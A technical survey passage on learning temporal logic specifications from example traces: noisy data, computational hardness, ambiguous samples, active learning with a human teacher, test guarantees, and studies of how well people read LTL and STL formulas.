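The methods for noisy data in the previous section allow some traces to have the wrong label, but a faulty sensor can make the trace itself wrong even when the label is right. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* replaces each recorded trace with a group of traces that could be the original, namely all those that differ from the recording in at most k truth values. For the two-step trace {a}, {b} over the propositions a and b, the group for k = 1 contains the recording and the four traces that differ from it in one value. The learner looks for a small formula that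 fits at least one trace in each group, though it may fail to do so for a permitted share of groups.

The groups grow quickly as k increases. Ten steps with three propositions contain 30 truth values, which gives 31 possible originals for k = 1 and 31,931 for k = 4. Using groups also means the data rule out fewer wrong formulas, because any formula that fits the recordings also fits the groups.

In the paper's main example, the true rule for an air conditioner is

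G((hot ∧ occupied) → X on).

In three of four tests with corrupted traces, the method learned G(on → occupied) instead. The paper counts this as partial recovery because the formula relates the right propositions. As a monitor, however, the learned rule would wrongly accept a hot, occupied room where the air conditioner never starts and wrongly reject an empty room where it is running. The user had also specified that "on" and "occupied" must appear in the formula. With the same hint, a standard learner found the same rule in one of the four tests and a similar one in another, and it was faster in all four.

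Six further tests used common LTL patterns. When the true rule was G(x₁ → G x₀), for example, the method learned G(x₁ → x₀) and the standard learner produced x₁ → G x₀. The method's formula is closer to the true rule in that it applies at every step. None of the method's formulas in the ten tests was equivalent to the true rule.

Unreliable advice from a person is easier to handle than unreliable traces. Roy and Huang built their learner on PriTL's enumeration and let a teacher add hints in plain language, such as "a delivery is missing". Correct hints reduced the number of traces that the teacher had to label by up to 16%. If the learner uses hints only to decide which candidates to compare first, a wrong hint can slow the search but cannot exclude the right formula. The learner still treats every label as correct, so one wrong label can exclude the right formula permanently.

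## How far can a learned specification be trusted?

A learned specification can fail in three ways: the search for a small formula may take too long, several formulas with different meanings may fit the sample, or people may misread the learned formula. Users can see when a search runs out of time, but a formula that fits the sample for the wrong reason looks like a correct one, and a reader who misunderstands it may approve it.

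### Why the search is hard

Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde (2023), in *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard*, study how hard it is to decide whether a sample of finite traces has a consistent formula of size at most k. Each step of a trace carries exactly one letter. They consider the 32 languages whose operators are drawn from X, F, G, "and" and "or", without "until" or negation. The problem is NP-complete for the 19 languages that combine X or F with "and", or X or G with "or", including the language with all five operators. No polynomial-time algorithm solves it for these languages unless P = NP.

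With a fixed alphabet, the other 13 have polynomial-time algorithms. Each of them uses only operators from one of these lists:

- X, F and G
- "and" and "or"
- G and "and"
- F and "or"

None of these languages can express "a, and later b", so the easy cases are of little practical use.

One of the paper's proofs starts from the hitting set problem, which is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether a committee of at most k people can include a member of every group in a given list. For example, with four people and the groups {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4}, a committee of persons 2 and 3 is enough, but a committee of one is not, because no one belongs to all three groups.

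1. Each person i gets a letter aᵢ, and there is one extra letter b.
2. Each group becomes a positive trace with one step per person. Step i is aᵢ if person i belongs to the group, and b otherwise. The three traces are a₁a₂bb, ba₂a₃b and bba₃a₄.
3. The only negative trace is bbbb.
4. A committee of k people gives a consistent formula of size 2k. Persons 2 and 3 cover all three groups, and F(a₂ ∨ a₃) has size 4.
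5. Conversely, a formula of size at most 2k has room for at most k letters. If none of them belonged to some group, changing that group's letters to b could not make the formula false. But this change turns the group's trace into bbbb, so the formula would accept the negative trace too. The people whose letters appear in a consistent formula therefore form a committee.

A fast learner could thus solve the hitting set problem quickly. This proof needs an alphabet that grows with the problem, and it fails if formulas may contain negation, because F ¬b then separates the traces whatever the groups are. Other proofs in the paper need only two or three letters, and some allow negated letters. For full LTL, *Learning Temporal Properties is NP-hard* (2023) gives a reduction from propositional satisfiability. *The Complexity of Learning Temporal Properties* (2024) again uses hitting set in all but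 one of its NP-hardness proofs.

Accepting a somewhat larger formula does not always make the learning problem tractable. For the language with only X and "and", a polynomial-time algorithm finds a formula at most three times the smallest size. For the language with only F and "and" and a growing alphabet, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a formula within a factor below about ln n of the smallest size, where n is the number of negative traces, unless P = NP.

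These are worst-case results, and the difficulty comes from the size of the formula rather than the amount of data. Mascle and colleagues describe a simple enumeration whose running time is linear in the number and length of the traces but exponential in the size of the formula. In Roy and Huang's experiments, the program generated an average of 536,000 formulas for targets of size 6 and 3.9 million for targets of size 7. An engineer can therefore usually add more traces and still learn a formula in a practical amount of time, but can allow only a few more operators in the formula.

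### A sample that fits three formulas

Suppose the owner of the delivery robot supplies one good run, {pickup}, {deliver}, and one bad run, {pickup}, ∅. No formula of size 1 separates them, but two formulas of size 2 do: F deliver ("the robot delivers at some point") and X deliver ("the robot delivers at the next step"). The actual delivery rule, G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)), also fits. The three formulas disagree on other traces:

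| Trace | F deliver | X deliver | Delivery rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| {pickup}, ∅, {deliver} | satisfied | violated | satisfied |
| {pickup}, {pickup}, {deliver} | satisfied | violated | violated |
| ∅, ∅ | violated | violated | satisfied |

The first two formulas are both wrong, but a learner that looks for the smallest formula has to choose between them arbitrarily. If the owner labels the three traces in the table, those labels rule out both formulas. But the delivery rule without its G, pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver), fits all five traces and is shorter than the full rule. It restricts the robot only if the first step contains a pickup.

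### Formulas that no finite sample can single out

More examples can rule out any particular rival formula, but there may be infinitely many rivals. For example, if p fits a sample of finite traces with at most 50 steps each, then p ∨ X⁵⁰p fits it too, because X⁵⁰p is false on every trace that short. A longer trace can rule out this rival, but then p ∨ X⁵¹p, or the same formula with a larger exponent, still fits.

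*Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples* (ten Cate, Fisman and Ohayon, 2026) identifies, for finite traces, the languages in which every formula has a finite sample that excludes all inequivalent formulas in the same language. Six maximal languages have this property, and all are quite limited. One language that has it combines X, "and" and a version of F that looks only at later steps. Combining "and" with the ordinary F, which includes the current step, is enough to lose the property.

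Their example is F(p ∧ q), which requires p and q at the same step. Its rivals are the formulas F(p ∧ F(q ∧ F(p ∧ …))), in which p and q alternate. (The printed version repeats q instead of alternating, so the negative trace {p}, {q} would rule it out.) Every trace with p and q at the same step satisfies all the rivals. On a trace without such a step, each change between p and q takes a new step, so a long enough rival is false on every negative trace in the sample. Infinite traces don't solve this problem either.

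A finite sample also cannot separate "the robot eventually delivers" from every formula of the form "the robot delivers within n steps". To solve this, ten Cate and colleagues introduce schematic examples, which are patterns that stand for many traces at once. For example, the pattern ∅*{deliver} stands for any number of idle steps followed by a delivery. Labelling it positive means that every such trace is acceptable, which rules out any deadline. With schematic examples, a finite sample can single out any formula built from "and", "or", the constants and the "later" version of F, such as F deliver or F(p ∧ q). But the user has to judge infinitely many traces with one answer.

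A limit on formula size also solves the problem. Only finitely many formulas over a fixed set of propositions have size at most 8, so one trace to distinguish the true formula from each rival is enough. But the result is correct only if the true formula is within the limit.

### Does a richer language raise the risk of a wrong fit?

A richer language can only add to the formulas that fit a sample. The positive trace {p}, {p} and the negative traces ∅, {p} and {p}, ∅ single out p ∧ X p among formulas with X and "and" over the propositions p and q. If the language also has "or", (p ∧ X p) ∨ q fits too. As ten Cate and colleagues observe, a sample that singles out a formula in a large class also does so in every smaller class containing that formula, but the reverse need not hold. By this argument, an engineer should choose the weakest language that might be able to express the rule.

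If a specification language cannot express the rule, more data will not help the learner find it. For example, LTL cannot express the rule that a battery is checked at every third step, so an LTL learner adds more next-operators with each larger sample. A PSL formula of size 7 states the rule exactly.

The extra candidate formulas in a richer language require relatively few additional traces. If a formula misclassifies at least 5% of traces, it fits m random, correctly labelled traces with probability at most 0.95ᵐ. With H formulas within the size limit, the probability that any formula this bad fits them all is at most H · 0.95ᵐ. Keeping this bound below 5% takes 328 traces for a million formulas and 373 for ten million, an increase of only 45. This assumes that the traces are a random sample of those on which the formula will be used. A richer language may also express a good specification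 in a smaller formula, which allows a lower size limit and so reduces H.

With a few hundred random traces, the risk of missing the true rule therefore matters more, and PSL is a reasonable choice if the rule might involve counting. This calculation gives no guarantee for either language when there are only ten or twenty hand-picked traces, and extra operators then mainly add wrong formulas that fit the traces.

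### Learning from good runs only

Only negative traces can show that a formula is too weak. If a formula fits a sample of positive traces, so does every formula it implies, including "true". Neider and Roy therefore call learning from positive traces alone ill-posed. The usual remedy, described earlier, is to set a size limit and look for a fitting formula for which no strictly stronger formula within the limit also fits.

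The size limit then determines how much behaviour the formula rules out, as negative examples otherwise would, and the user has to choose it. Suppose the good runs are {pickup}, {deliver} and {pickup}, ∅, {deliver}. With a limit of 2, the formulas pickup, F deliver and ¬deliver all qualify as strongest, because none of them implies another. A learner could return ¬deliver, which requires only that the robot does not deliver at step 0. With a large enough limit, the strongest formula accepts exactly the two recorded runs. A good limit is somewhere in between, but the user cannot find it from positive runs alone.

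### Asking a teacher about disagreements

In the method of Roy and Huang, the learner chooses which traces the user has to label. Older active learners ask the user whether a proposed formula is correct and, if not, for a trace that proves it wrong. Someone who cannot write temporal logic can hardly answer such a question, but may well be able to say whether a particular run is acceptable. The method works as follows:

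1. The teacher labels some initial traces, ten in the experiments.
2. The learner generates all LTLf formulas up to a size limit and keeps every one that is consistent with the labels. It starts with small formulas, and the smallest consistent one becomes the hypothesis.
3. It picks a rival from the remaining candidates and looks for a trace on which the two disagree. It first tries a stored list of short traces. If none works, it applies formula progression to both formulas, one step at a time, until their verdicts differ.
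4. If no such trace exists, the rival means the same as the hypothesis, and the learner discards it without asking anything.
5. Otherwise the teacher labels the trace. Either answer refutes the hypothesis or the rival, and the learner also removes all other candidates that the label contradicts. If the hypothesis falls, the rival replaces it.
6. The learner stops when no remaining candidate differs from the hypothesis.

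In the sample with F deliver and X deliver, the one-step trace {deliver} distinguishes the two formulas. The owner accepts it because nothing was picked up, so X deliver is eliminated. At one point in the paper's own run on the delivery rule, the hypothesis was G(pickup → F X deliver), which allows two pickups before a delivery. The rival at that point was the delivery rule. The teacher rejected the trace {pickup}, {pickup}, {deliver}, so the delivery rule became the new hypothesis. The run took 16 labels with a correct hint and 20 without.

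The experiments covered 36 target formulas in 5,540 runs. For 20 of the targets, the learner could show the teacher any trace. The other 16 belonged to four simulated environments, such as a grid-world taxi, and the learner could use only traces that the environment allows. When the learner compared the hypothesis with all rivals, it found every target. When it could show any trace, it needed an average of 16.2 labels, including the initial ten. In the environments it needed an average of 12.5. The theorem behind the method guarantees only that the number of further labels stays below the number of inequivalent formulas, which can be very large, but in practice a single label usually removes many candidates.

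In the environments, the target formula counts as found if a run returns any formula equivalent to it there. In the taxi world, for example, "the passenger reaches the goal" and "the taxi picks up the passenger, who then reaches the goal" are true on the same possible traces, so labelling traces cannot distinguish them. Only 30 of the 80 runs returned the target formula itself, while the others returned one equivalent to it within the environment. If an engineer reuses such a formula for a system where other traces are possible, it may no longer mean what the teacher intended.

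In every run, the learner also had a size limit set to the target's size plus one, which a real user could not provide. With a limit of 9, a single run generated 31.4 million formulas, took 70 seconds and used 3.4 gigabytes of memory.

### What wrong answers do

The teacher in all these runs was a program that evaluated the target formula, so it never made a mistake. Roy and Huang leave a study with human users and noisy labels to future work. Their results show how many correct answers the method needs, but not whether people can provide them. If a person mislabels each trace independently with a probability of 5%, the chance that 16 labels are all correct, as the method requires, is about 44%.

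The learner can first compare the rival formulas that match a hint, or it can use the hint as a filter, searching only among formulas that match it and widening the search if none is consistent. When used as filters, correct hints about the type of problem, such as "something required is missing", reduced the average number of labels from 16.2 to 14.6 over free traces and from 12.5 to 10.5 in the environments.

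When incorrect hints were used as a ranking, they changed the number of labels by at most 3%, and the learner still found every target. When they were used as a filter, they reduced success to 74 of 100 runs over free traces and 43 of 80 in the environments. More specific wrong hints, which name the events involved, reduced it to 58 of 100. Some of these failures are harmless, such as returning F G a for the target G F a, because the two formulas differ over finite traces only on the empty trace. Even so, a filter can lose the correct formula and saves only about two labels per run, so ranking is the safer default when hints come from people.

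The specific hints must also be translated into formulas, and the experiments assume that this translation is correct. Existing translators make mistakes, so *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) adds a step that withholds doubtful translations to keep accepted errors within a set limit.

### What a passed test guarantees

When the learner has finished, the teacher can test the formula by labelling fresh random traces. If the formula misclassifies a share ε of such traces, it passes P tests with probability (1 − ε)ᴾ, which is at most e^(−εP). Setting this bound equal to δ gives the paper's guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, either the formula fails a test or its error rate is at most ln(1/δ)/P. For δ = 0.05, passing 60 tests supports an error rate of at most 5%, and passing 300 supports at most 1%. Even 60 tests require almost ten times as many labels as the 6.2 that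 the learner requested.

The error rate applies to traces from the same source as the tests. Roy and Huang show how much the source matters by testing hypotheses from a version of the learner that compares only three rivals at a time and sometimes stops too early. Over free traces, 60 tests exposed all 44 wrong hypotheses. In the environments, where random actions produced the test traces, 60 tests exposed only 3 of 135 wrong hypotheses, and 300 tests exposed 21. The undetected hypotheses had an estimated error of at most 0.2% on random runs.

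A formula can be right on 99.8% of random runs and wrong on most of the trained policy's runs, which are the ones its monitor will check. An agent that acts at random in an office rarely fetches coffee and takes it to the right room, so random runs seldom test a rule about that task, while a trained agent spends nearly all its time on it. The test traces should therefore come from the policy itself, and the engineer should repeat the test after retraining.

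### How well do people read the formulas?

Researchers often justify learning temporal logic instead of a neural classifier by saying that people can read the result. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, examined 25 papers that claim such interpretability and found that none had tested it on people.

The most direct evidence for LTL comes from Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*. After a first round with 90 students to collect typical mistakes, they tested two further classes and a group of researchers who had worked with LTL. The table gives the share of wrong answers:

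| Participants | Formula to English | English to formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

So people read formulas better than they write them, which is an argument for learning specifications. But these formulas were very short, and even researchers misread about one in seven. Half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 showed signs of believing that p U q can be true even if q never happens.

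Another common mistake was to read a formula as if it began with G. Eight of the 57 students and four of the 11 read red → X X X red as a rule for every step, though it constrains the trace only if the red light is on at the first step. The delivery rule and its version without G, which fitted the five-trace sample above, differ in the same way. A reader who makes this mistake will approve the version without G, believing it to be the intended rule.

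People also make errors when they label traces. When the 57 students judged whether a given trace satisfies a given formula, 64 of their 513 answers (12%) showed a misconception about LTL. A teacher in active learning compares traces with an intention rather than a formula, so the error rate may differ, but it is unlikely to be zero.

Studies of STL set a harder task. Siu and colleagues gave 62 people a map of a capture-the-flag game and a set of rules for one team's movements, then asked whether every plan that obeys the rules wins, some permitted plan loses, or no plan can obey the rules. On average, participants answered 45% of the questions correctly, compared with 33% for random guessing. They tended to call a specification valid whether it was or not, and when the rules allowed a loss, they were wrong more often than right. Participants who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but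 they were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

In *STL*, a follow-up study by Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), 55 people could answer only "valid" or "invalid". One group only read the rules. Two other groups also constructed example paths, one with feedback on whether the paths obeyed the rules and one without. The groups scored 62%, 67% and 66%, where guessing would score 50%. Constructing paths roughly doubled the time people spent but did not significantly improve their scores. With about 15 people per group, the study could have missed a gain of ten percentage points. Without feedback, 34% of the paths people constructed broke the rules they were meant to illustrate.

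### Are small formulas interpretable?

Most people can put a short LTL formula into words, with an error rate of 15% to 24%. But to approve a specification, they have to think of everything it permits, and people tested on this with STL formulas did only moderately better than chance. Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference, so unfamiliar symbols are not the main obstacle.

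Siu and colleagues also found no significant effect of formula size. Size may still matter, because there was a slight trend towards more errors on larger formulas, and even the smallest had 17 symbols. Siu told MIT News that the rule sets in the study were much shorter than those of any real system. Many of the LTL formulas in the learning experiments are much smaller than 17 symbols, but the formulas learned for the railway gate have an average of 37 operators.

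A tool could show people runs that a formula only just permits, instead of asking them to approve the formula itself. Hurley and colleagues suggest generating runs with a small satisfaction margin for this purpose. Distinguishing traces play a similar role for LTL, since each one is accepted by one plausible formula and rejected by another. No test has yet shown that either method improves people's decisions.

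### Are regular expressions easier to read?

The closest evidence comes from Czepa, Amiri and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling compliance specifications in linear temporal logic, event processing language*. They asked 215 students to write rules in one of three notations: LTL, an event processing language with a "followed by" operator, or a catalogue of ready-made patterns such as "a precedes b". The table shows the average score for correct meaning, and its last column covers students from both courses.

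| Notation | Bachelor's students | Master's students | At least one year in industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL | 28% | 31% | 31% |
| Event processing language | 38% | 50% | 44% |
| Patterns | 50% | 47% | 49% |

Both alternatives did significantly better than LTL in all three groups. "Followed by" resembles the sequence operator of regular expressions, so the result gives some support to the idea that people find sequences easier than nested temporal operators. But the students wrote rules rather than reading them, and the event processing language differs from LTL in other ways too. For example, its users write separate patterns for the events that change a verdict, such as from "satisfied so far" to "violated".

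There seems to be no controlled study of how well people read or write PSL. Its formulas are often shorter, but the swapped traces in the paper on learning PSL show that even specialists make mistakes with them.
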